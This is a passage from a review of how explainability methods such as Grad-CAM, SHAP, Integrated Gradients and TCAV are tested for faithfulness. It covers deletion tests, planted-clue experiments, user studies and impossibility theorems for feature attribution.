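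Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend strongly on how patches are removed, but in their results the replacement mostly changed how far the methods were from random order and had less effect on which ones did best. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two lowest areas in every column, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error.

The choice between deletion and insertion mattered more for some of the weaker methods. With attention masking, Grad-SAM was clearly better than random order at deletion, but at insertion the difference was well within the margin of error (an area of 0.525 against 0.505). Grad-CAM had the highest insertion area, 0.637. When only the first 30% of patches counted, Gradient Attention Rollout had a slightly lower deletion area than Grad-CAM.

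Two of the seven methods produce the same map for every class. To compare them fairly with the others, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random order, and the two class-independent methods did better, at 0.407 and 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from separating the evidence for different classes.

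The maps' appearance was a poor guide to these results. In the paper's malignant example, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse, yet Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods. The study covers one network and a small test set, so its ranking may not hold elsewhere. The classifier's modest accuracy matters less, because a faithful explanation should describe any model, accurate or not.

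### A network that looks at the hand

Grad-CAM did very well in a study of sign language. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and tested its maps on 200 photographs. Grad-CAM++ is a variant that draws tighter maps.

| Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
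| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Grad-CAM's maps covered the signing hand even in front of brightly coloured lockers and a whiteboard full of writing. When the researchers randomised the network's last layers, the maps lost their focus on the hand. Grad-CAM++ picked out the fingers, which made it look more precise, but it scored worse. Ahmed and Syfullah suggest that the network uses the whole hand, so the broader map is more faithful.

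These results are good evidence that the network relies mainly on the hand. They are weaker evidence for the details of the maps, because removing pixels in random order scatters small holes across the picture, while Grad-CAM removes a solid region. A fairer control would be a blob of the same size in a random place, or an outline of the hand. The random scores also differ greatly between the two tests, although the paper describes a blurred baseline for both. If both tests replaced pixels in the same way, their random scores should be about equal, so the deletion test may have used something harsher than blurring.

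Knowing that the network uses the hand doesn't explain its mistakes. For each of five misclassified photographs, Ahmed and Syfullah drew one map for the correct sign and one for the sign the network predicted. Both maps highlighted the same hand in all five.

### Changing a language model from the inside

Researchers can run a similar test inside a language model by changing part of its activations and measuring the effect on its output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at one layer into 32,768 parts. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell from these parts whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. SHAP then scored how much each part contributed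 to the classifiers' outputs.

Next, they increased 116 of the parts in GPT-2 itself, one at a time, and measured how each increase changed the difference between the model's logits for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between these effects and the SHAP values, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

| Classifier | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
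|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP therefore predicted moderately well which parts would have large effects, but neither correlation for the direction of those effects was distinguishable from zero. Integrated Gradients did about as well as SHAP. For the small neural network, SHAP and the two gradient-based methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, much higher than their correlations with the measured effects, so agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

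SHAP explained what the classifiers used, but the experiment changed GPT-2, which may not use the same information to choose its next word. The results therefore don't show that SHAP misdescribed the classifiers. The test is relevant to people who use such classifiers to study language models, but it is a harsh test of SHAP.

Averaging also explains much of the failure on direction, at least for the linear classifier. Suppose a part has a weight of 2 and is equally often 0 or 1, with a baseline of 0.5. Its SHAP value is −1 in half the sentences and +1 in the other half, so the average is zero. If the sample contains 51% ones, the average is +0.02, and if it contains 49%, −0.02. The sign of the average therefore depends on chance, even though increasing the part's value always raises the classifier's score. The linear classifier's own weights, which don't have this problem, predicted the direction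 with a correlation of 0.410.

SHAP values for single sentences don't cancel out like this. They did better on direction, but not by enough to be very useful. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed parts that were active in a sentence, the average correlation with direction was 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the neural network.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. SHAP was much better at finding the effect of an addition than of a deletion. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP usually ranked the parts of the model whose activations had changed above other parts, scoring 0.792 where guessing would score 0.5. When they deleted the only positive or negative word, SHAP scored 0.520. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many parts.

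### Is faithfulness the right goal?

A method often passes one test of faithfulness and fails another. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, conclude that faithfulness is too broad a goal for evaluating saliency methods. Any explanation shorter than a full list of the network's weights has to leave things out, and what it should leave out depends on who will use it. *Saliency Cards* proposes documenting each method on a card that covers ten attributes, such as whether repeated runs give the same map, how many features it highlights, and whether it responds to changes in the input, the label or the model.

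The nine interviewees had conflicting needs. A computational biologist wanted maps with few highlighted features, because colleagues had to interpret long chains of amino acids. A developer of saliency methods wanted every relevant feature, since a short list might leave out a spurious one. A radiologist wanted maps that are consistent from run to run and don't depend on settings that someone could get wrong. For example, Integrated Gradients with the usual black baseline gives black pixels in an X-ray an attribution of zero, even if they show a fracture.

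This is a convincing argument against judging methods by a single score, but an incomplete map is different from a misleading one. If a network relies mostly on snow and a little on the ears, a map that shows only the snow is incomplete, though a user who wants a simple map may accept it. A map that shows only the ears is misleading, and the user has no reason to want it.

Some uses also depend directly on faithfulness. One person Boggust and colleagues interviewed checks whether changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, changes a model's decision. If an explanation gives race a low score when changing it would reverse the decision, the researcher could approve a discriminatory model. Boggust and colleagues make this point themselves, calling the requirement "input sensitivity". Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to divide faithfulness into separate requirements, and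 a fairness audit would still need the explanation to meet this one. Poolpol and colleagues likewise argue that doctors shouldn't interpret a saliency map, however sensible it looks, until someone has tested it against the model.

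## Image or caption? Tests in which the right explanation is known

In a deletion test, the experimenter damages the picture to infer what the network used. Experimenters can also plant a clue in the training data, such as a written word or a hospital's tag, and check that the network has learned to use it. They then know roughly what a faithful explanation should highlight. The snow behind the wolves was such a clue.

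Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text developed by Bastings and colleagues, who insert words that give away the label, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether an explanation ranks those words near the top. Zhou, Booth and colleagues altered datasets for the same purpose in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) and found several deficiencies in saliency maps and in explanations based on attention weights.

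Confirming that the model uses the clue matters as much as planting it. A network may ignore a clue even if it predicts the label well, and an explanation that highlights that clue is then wrong.

### Zebras, cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a one-word caption at the bottom of each. In one version of the dataset, the caption always matched the picture. In the others, they replaced captions with random words, so a cab might be captioned "rabbit". At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level from 0% to 100%.

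A network could learn to classify these pictures from the photograph, the caption or both. To find out which each had used, the researchers tested all four networks on photographs without captions. A network that had depended on the caption would do badly. All four could recognise cabs from the photograph, including the one trained on captions that were always right. Their accuracy on cucumbers, however, rose with the amount of noise in the training captions.

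For TCAV, the researchers made one concept from pictures of each class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. The scores for these concepts followed the networks' accuracies. The image concept scored high for cabs in every network, while its score for cucumbers rose with the noise level.

Then 50 people recruited online looked at saliency maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, for the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each person judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task they saw four photographs with their maps, rated how important the image and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were. They correctly identified the more important clue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They said they were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

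### Was it a fair comparison?

The 52% is an average over very different results. Whenever one type of map led people to the more important clue, the other type did not. Some maps therefore helped more than others, but a user could not have known which type to trust.

TCAV's inventors ran the experiment and read the TCAV scores themselves, without showing them to the workers. A worker who saw a score of 0.9 for the image and 0.4 for the caption would probably have answered correctly, but mainly because TCAV had already turned the question into two numbers. Saliency maps can also produce two numbers if someone adds up the scores over the caption and over the rest of the picture. The experiment therefore shows that people had trouble reading these maps, but it is weaker evidence of whether the maps contained the answer. It covered only two types of map and did not include LIME or Grad-CAM.

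The right answer was also only approximate. At 100% noise the captions were random, so they could not have helped the network, and the image must have mattered more. At 0% noise, the network's high accuracy without captions shows that the image was enough, but not which clue mattered more when both were present. A picture of a cab with the caption "zebra" would have been a better test. In the study's most striking error, people thought the caption mattered more to the 0% network's recognition of cabs, but they may have been partly right. At 100% noise, where the answer is much more certain, they saw no clear difference between the two clues.

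### Dogs in bamboo forests

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, replaced the human judges with measurements. (Been Kim also led the work on TCAV.) They pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, in every combination, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. An explanation should give a dog a much higher importance score for the first network than for the second. To score an object in a saliency map, they averaged the scores of its pixels.

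TCAV showed the largest difference between the two networks, with Grad-CAM just behind. Both methods also did best on a finer test with ten networks that classify scenes. The first of the ten was trained on images in which only bamboo forests contained a dog, the second on images in which two kinds of scene did, and so on up to all ten. Removing the dog cut the first network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, but hardly changed the tenth's. TCAV and Grad-CAM closely followed this decline in the dog's importance, while Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed and always showed the dog's outline.

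Grad-CAM's result suggests that the caption experiment might have gone better for saliency maps with a different choice of method.

Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left a network's logits almost unchanged. A faithful map should assign little importance to such a dog. But most methods, apart from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, scored the area much higher with the dog than without it in over 80% of the pictures.

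### A colour that the network ignored

TCAV did far worse when the planted clue was correlated with the class but the network didn't use it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and the researchers varied how closely the colour matched the label. They could then change only a bar's colour and measure how much the network's output changed. In the table, 0 means colour had no effect and 1 means it had the largest possible effect.

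| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In another case, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network still ignored colour, but TCAV gave colour the highest possible score, 1.

TCAV scores don't measure the size of an effect, so a score of 0.96 is consistent with an effect of 0.39. But a score of 1 for a colour that has no effect would mislead almost anyone.

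The choice of example pictures may explain why TCAV did so much better in the other two experiments. Kim and colleagues used captions on shuffled pixels, and Yang and Kim used dogs in many kinds of scenes, so their examples separated the clue from the class. Someone checking a real network may not have such examples, particularly if the suspected clue nearly always appears with the class.

### Finding a fault that someone suspects

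In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the backgrounds.

They used SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the 2018 sanity checks, to compare the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlighted the whole background and none of the animal. LIME scored 0.59, Kernel SHAP 0.58, the plain gradient 0.62 and Integrated Gradients 0.70. VarGrad and SmoothGrad with squared gradients, which had done very well in the retraining tests, scored below 0.08.

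All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second, easier standard, which weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the background without an animal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify this fault. That conclusion seems fair for most of the methods, but the second standard mainly tests whether a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal.

Other faults hardly showed in the maps. When the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training pictures, the maps for those pictures looked much like maps from a network trained on the right labels, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

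They also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the network's predictions and one of three kinds of gradient-based map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 when the network was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on backgrounds. Networks with other faults, such as wrongly labelled training data or a randomised last layer, got lower ratings, but the testers rejected those mainly because the predictions were wrong.

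The testers were sensible to use wrong breed names, which are excellent evidence of a fault. Yet the study is often cited as a warning that people ignore explanations, and its summary stresses how much the testers relied on predictions. With the planted backgrounds, most testers explained their judgement by saying that the map highlighted something unexpected. The maps probably helped there, but no group judged the networks without maps, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

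### False alarms

A method that always highlights hospital tags will look very good in a test where the network relies on the tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore also included networks that did not rely on a planted clue. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The planted clue was a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class.

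A network counted as faulty if adding the clue to other pictures switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if each of the three clues did so less than 10% of the time. The table gives the similarity between the maps of tagged pictures and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity should be high for a faulty network and low for a sound one.

| Map | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
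|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, the maps distinguished the two networks to some extent, and Integrated Gradients did so best. On the dog photographs, the maps hardly distinguished them, so someone who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. A simpler and much better test is to add and remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes, which is how the researchers classified the networks.

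None of the maps showed the blurred background clearly, even in networks that relied on it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but it also missed the blur.

### When nobody knows what to look for

A person checking a network often doesn't know what its fault might be. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues used pictures without the planted clue to compare explanations of faulty networks with explanations of sound ones. TCAV's scores for medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ detectably between the two kinds of network.

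The result for saliency maps is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. But for three of the four methods, the two networks' maps of tagless hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak by their own rule of thumb. The maps of two sound networks might differ just as much, though, and a person with only one network has no second set of maps to compare. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown faults after all, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation for this purpose.

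The problem is also harder when people look only at pictures without the clue. Anyone who looks through enough X-rays from the same hospital will probably see a tag.

The 2022 paper also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Only some of them knew that the network might rely on a spurious clue. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a list of the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

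| What people saw | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty network, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations is effective when people don't know about the clue, which is right if "effective" means that people reject the network. But even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty network one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. An explanation may be enough to make someone hesitate, which is useful if they then test the network properly.

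### Watermarks, and SHAP's trouble with them

A recent planted-clue test includes a version of SHAP. In *Feature salience*, researchers put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some networks on data in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, others on data in which half of each did, and the rest on photographs without watermarks. The first group learned to use the watermark. Their score for separating cats from dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer correlated with the label.

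The researchers then applied five methods, including Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP values using gradients. If a photograph had a watermark, the pixels it covered got about twice the average importance, regardless of which data the network was trained on. For Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, the presence of a watermark explained over 60% of the variation in this score, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training or equally common on both animals explained 2%.

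Part of the problem seems to be how computers encode brightness. The watermark made pixels brighter, and bright pixels normally have high values. When the researchers reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it, even though the pictures showed the same thing and the networks were about as accurate as before. Methods that multiply by a pixel's distance from a baseline can easily behave like this.

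The test is a little harsh in two ways. The researchers ignored the signs of the scores, which might have shown that the watermark pushed consistently towards "dog" only in the networks that had learned to use it. And some highlighting of the watermark was justified even in networks trained without it, because it made them slightly less accurate. The networks trained with it equally often on both animals are the more convincing case, because it stood out in their maps even though their accuracy hardly depended on it.

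SHAP can also understate a clue that a model uses if another clue makes it redundant. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, studied language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. If two words both support an answer, removing one might lower the logit from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so an explanation of the probability makes the word look unimportant. In tests with planted rules, Kernel SHAP did better on the logit than on the probability when either of two clues was enough, but worse when the rule required both. On ordinary text, using the logit brought no consistent benefit.

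### Does a better map mean a better network?

Someone who finds a shortcut may try to remove it by training the network to produce maps that highlight the right object. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this approach with their pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. The planted clue was the coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the label, or a tint over the whole picture. They measured each network's accuracy on pictures where the clue was random to see whether it still relied on the clue.

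Training the maps raised a measure of how much importance fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Adding training pictures that showed only the clothing improved accuracy more, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. This worked best for the square and for backgrounds that closely matched the label. It helped less with the tint, which is still there in pictures of the clothing alone.

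These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the strength of each kind of training by its accuracy on pictures with a random clue. Even so, training the maps made little difference to what the networks relied on. A developer who judged the repair by the new maps would have thought it far more successful than it was.

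## What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot show: the impossibility theorems

Many of the failures so far have a possible remedy, such as a better baseline, a finer map or more samples. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) describe one that no such remedy can fix. They asked whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients can show if a model's output will rise, fall or stay the same when one feature goes up a little and the others don't change. They proved that for flexible models, including neural networks, neither method can guarantee better answers than random guessing, even if its scores are calculated exactly.

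### Complete and linear

The theorem covers every method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over the baseline values.

A method is linear if scores add up when models do. If a lender's model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two. The simplest case is an additive model, which has a separate part for each feature: $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. SHAP and Integrated Gradients then both give feature $j$ the score

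$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

People usually count both properties as advantages. The problem comes from the last term, which is an average over baseline values. Many of these values may be far from $x$, so the score depends on what the model does far from $x$. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient or LIME, because neither is complete.

### A negative score where the output is rising

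A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let $f(x) = x^2 - x$, let the input be $x = 1$, and let the baseline be 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The output is 0 at the input. At the two baselines it is −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64. Because there is only one feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients must both give it a score of $0 - 0.64 = -0.64$ to satisfy completeness.

But the slope of this curve is $2x - 1$, which is +1 at the input. Raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering it to 0.9 lowers the output to −0.09. Someone who wanted a higher output and took the negative score as a reason to lower $x$ would move $x$ in the wrong direction.

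The negative score comes entirely from the more distant baseline value, −0.8. With −0.8 as the only baseline, the score would be −1.44, and with 0.8 it would be +0.16. The curve falls until $x = 0.5$ and then rises, so −0.8 is on the far side of the dip, where the output is high. The high output there has no bearing on how the output changes just above or below 1.

### Why no rule for reading the scores can help

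A user might consider more than the sign of a score. To cover every way of reading the scores, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as running a test. The user must use the scores to decide, for example, whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases within a small range around the input.

Sensitivity is the probability that the user answers "rises" when the output does rise, and specificity is the probability that they answer "falls" when it falls. Both are for the worst case, meaning the model on which the user's rule does worst. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Guessing always gives a total of 1, and the theorem shows that no rule based on complete and linear scores can beat it:

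$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

The proof assumes that the models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further from it, as neural networks easily can. It also assumes that some of the baseline values lie outside the range the user is asking about.

Under these assumptions, one can give a model any score by changing it far from the input, without changing its behaviour nearby. The table shows four possible models for the earlier example. Between 0.9 and 1.1, two follow $x^2 - x$ and two follow $1 - x$.

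| Between 0.9 and 1.1 | Output at 1 | Output at 0.8 | Output at −0.8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 | −0.16 | 1.44 | −0.64 |
| Rises | 0 | −0.16 | −0.84 | +0.50 |
| Falls | 0 | 0.20 | 1.08 | −0.64 |
| Falls | 0 | 0.20 | −1.20 | +0.50 |

The first and third models have the same output and the same score, −0.64, but the first rises where the third falls. A rule that returns "rises" 90% of the time for that score is right 90% of the time about the first model and 10% of the time about the third, so the two probabilities add up to 1. They also add up to 1 for any other rule and any other score.

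Having more features doesn't help, because each feature's term in an additive model can be changed separately, so the other features' scores provide no information about it. The argument also applies when users want to know whether the output changes at all, as they would for a feature they suspect is spurious.

### Ordinary trained networks

Networks aren't normally trained to fool SHAP, so the worst case might be rare. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* therefore tested the methods on eight datasets, including tabular and image data, with ten networks for each. One task was recourse, which means working out how to change a feature to get a better output, as an applicant might after a bank refuses a loan. The other was to detect spurious features by judging whether the output depended on a feature for inputs close to the one being explained.

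SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on these tasks. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

These results make it hard to dismiss the theorem as applying only to contrived models. They matter less to someone who uses a saliency map only to find the right part of a picture. Some methods did reasonably well at that separate task when experimenters planted a clue.

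### Is it the wrong question for SHAP?

A guarantee for the worst case may be too much to ask, because users often know something about their model. If they know it is linear, SHAP's scores reveal the slope. For example, if a blood pressure 20 points above average has a score of +0.6, each point adds 0.03. But users can't assume that a neural network is linear, and the scores don't show whether it is. The experiments also found little sign that ordinary training makes the problem go away.

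A better reply is that SHAP was never meant to answer this question. The score of −0.64 correctly measures how the output at $x = 1$ differs from the average output over the baseline. On this view, the theorem identifies a misuse of SHAP rather than a fault in it.

That seems right, but Sarpong and Commey found such misuse in published work. Also, a refused applicant will usually care much more about what to change than about how their score differs from the average.

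*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay for practitioners, defends these methods more generally by objecting to "explainability perfectionism". It accepts complaints such as the lack of an agreed definition of feature importance, but mostly as guidance for future research. This defence works well against complaints of that kind, but less well here, because Bilodeau and colleagues define the task precisely and there is a simple way to do it without SHAP.

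### What stability adds

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proposes an easier test, which counts an explanation as informative if it rules out something about the model's predictions on other inputs. The test starts with all the models in some class that make the same prediction for an input, then keeps only those that also have the same explanation. The explanation passes if, for at least some random samples of other inputs, the remaining models cannot produce every set of outputs that the original group could.

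SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. With marginal averages, an input's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that input. A very deep tree can assign any outputs to any finite sample of other inputs, using leaves small enough to exclude the inputs SHAP depends on. The SHAP values stay the same whatever those outputs are.

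SHAP becomes informative if the depth of the trees is limited, because a tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves. But the proof uses a sample with about as many points as the tree has leaves, which can be over a million for a tree of depth 20.

Gradients are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even those whose slopes can't exceed a fixed limit, because the slope can change abruptly just beyond the input. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. A gradient accurately describes the effect of a tiny step, but that alone doesn't justify a conclusion about a larger one.

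Günther and colleagues argue that the explanation methods aren't to blame for this, since a few numbers about one input can't pin down an arbitrarily complex model. Their proposed remedy is to give the user more information, and a follow-up shows how this could work for SHAP. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, call the SHAP values at $x_0$ locally stable if each one changes by no more than a stated tolerance $\varepsilon_j$ within a region $U$ around the input:

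$$|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x_0)| \le \varepsilon_j \quad \text{for all } x \in U$$

The SHAP values and the average output add up to the prediction, so within the region the prediction can't change by more than the sum of the tolerances. Suppose a model with three features gives a patient a probability of 0.7, and each feature's SHAP value has a tolerance of 0.05. Every patient in the region then gets a probability between 0.55 and 0.85. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values with such a guarantee are informative if the region contains a share of the population and the tolerances are small enough.

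However, "small enough" is a loose requirement. For an output of 0.7, the tolerances can add up to anything less than 0.7. If they total 0.65, the explanation still counts as informative, even though the guarantee rules out only probabilities below 0.05. The proof also relies on the range of outputs rather than on how SHAP divides the credit, so a user could learn the same thing from the range alone.

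Stability also doesn't show which way the output will move. Günther and colleagues trained a model on heart disease records and plotted the SHAP value of age for one patient and the 50 most similar ones. The values rose with age, but when they raised this patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. SHAP values for other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and the plot leaves those changes out. It is sure to match the model's response only if the model is additive.

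Günther and colleagues therefore suggest publishing SHAP plots on an "explanation card" that also shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the age of each similar patient is varied. If the two are far apart, the reader knows not to use the plot to predict the effect of age. This is a sensible precaution, though they leave tests with users to future work. The card's most useful information comes from running the model on altered records, which doesn't require SHAP.

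### A score of zero for the feature that matters

The theorem allows for SHAP to score a feature at zero when the output depends on it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example in which this happens. A model has two features, each of which can be 0 or 1:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
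| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input in the first row, the output stays at 1 as long as feature 1 is 1, whatever the value of feature 2.

If all four rows are equally common, the average output is 0.75. The average is 1 if only feature 1 is known, and 1.25 if only feature 2 is known. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

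Feature 1 gets a zero because two effects cancel. Most people would take the zero to mean that the feature has no effect, and they would be wrong about both features, because changing feature 1 would move the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing feature 2 would do nothing.

Létoffé and colleagues describe similar cases for classifiers and for models with continuous features and outputs. They propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the quantity it divides among the features. A set of features gets a value of 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

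Létoffé and colleagues compared the new scores with SHAP's on eleven datasets. They measured how much the two methods' top five features overlapped, giving most weight to the highest ranks, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that the two methods are essentially uncorrelated, which is fair for the digits but not for the irises, or for another dataset where the overlap was about 0.7.

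The comparison also can't show which ranking is more useful, because the two methods measure different things. The new scores identify the features that keep a prediction from changing, but they have no sign, so a loan applicant couldn't learn from them whether to raise or lower anything. For complex models, the software checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so it may not hold for the rest.

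### Two correlated features and many possible models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different kind of limit, which appears when someone retrains the same model. Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. The two are strongly correlated, so the model can predict about equally well by relying more on either one. Which one it relies on more may depend on the random numbers used in training.

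Caraker and colleagues show that no ranking of such features can simultaneously agree with each model's own importance scores, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. A ranking that orders every pair must put either income or the debt ratio first. If it puts income first and stays the same after retraining, it will contradict any model that relies more on the debt ratio. The same argument applies if the debt ratio comes first.

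The argument applies to SHAP and to any other attribution method, because it doesn't depend on how the scores are calculated. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, it doesn't suggest that the scores are misleading about any one model. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values, and reporting a tie when the data don't show which of two features matters more. This is good advice for a researcher who wants to know which features help predict an outcome. It is less suitable for someone who was refused a loan by one particular model, because if that model relied on the debt ratio, an average that shows a tie would hide this.

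### Running the model instead

To learn how the output responds to a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the much simpler method of changing the feature and running the model again. In the example of $x^2 - x$, the outputs of −0.09 at 0.9, 0 at 1 and 0.11 at 1.1 correctly suggest that the output rises with $x$ near 1. Planted-clue experiments use the same method when they add a tag to an X-ray and check whether the prediction changes.

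The method needs enough random inputs near the original, because a small sample can miss exceptions. If the output moves the wrong way for 5% of such inputs, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee on the method's sensitivity and specificity. In one setting, this guarantee requires about 20,000 evaluations of the model, four times as many as LIME used for a single prediction in the 2016 tests, but far fewer than an exact SHAP calculation with 20 features and 100 baseline records. Like LIME, the method needs only the model's outputs.

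Direct querying works only once the user has decided which feature to change, how far to change it, and how large a change in the output matters. Someone who doesn't suspect that a classifier relies on snow won't think to remove it, and testing every combination of patches in a photograph would take far too long. An attribution method can still suggest what to test, but it would be a mistake to treat its scores as the result of the test.

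The question also has to match what will happen in practice. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and learns that she would get it if her bank balance were $14,000 instead of $4,000. If she can save $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she has enough to reapply. Running the model with the higher balance and her present age doesn't show whether she would get the loan then, because the model might treat a 34-year-old differently.

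## Can people predict the model after seeing an explanation?

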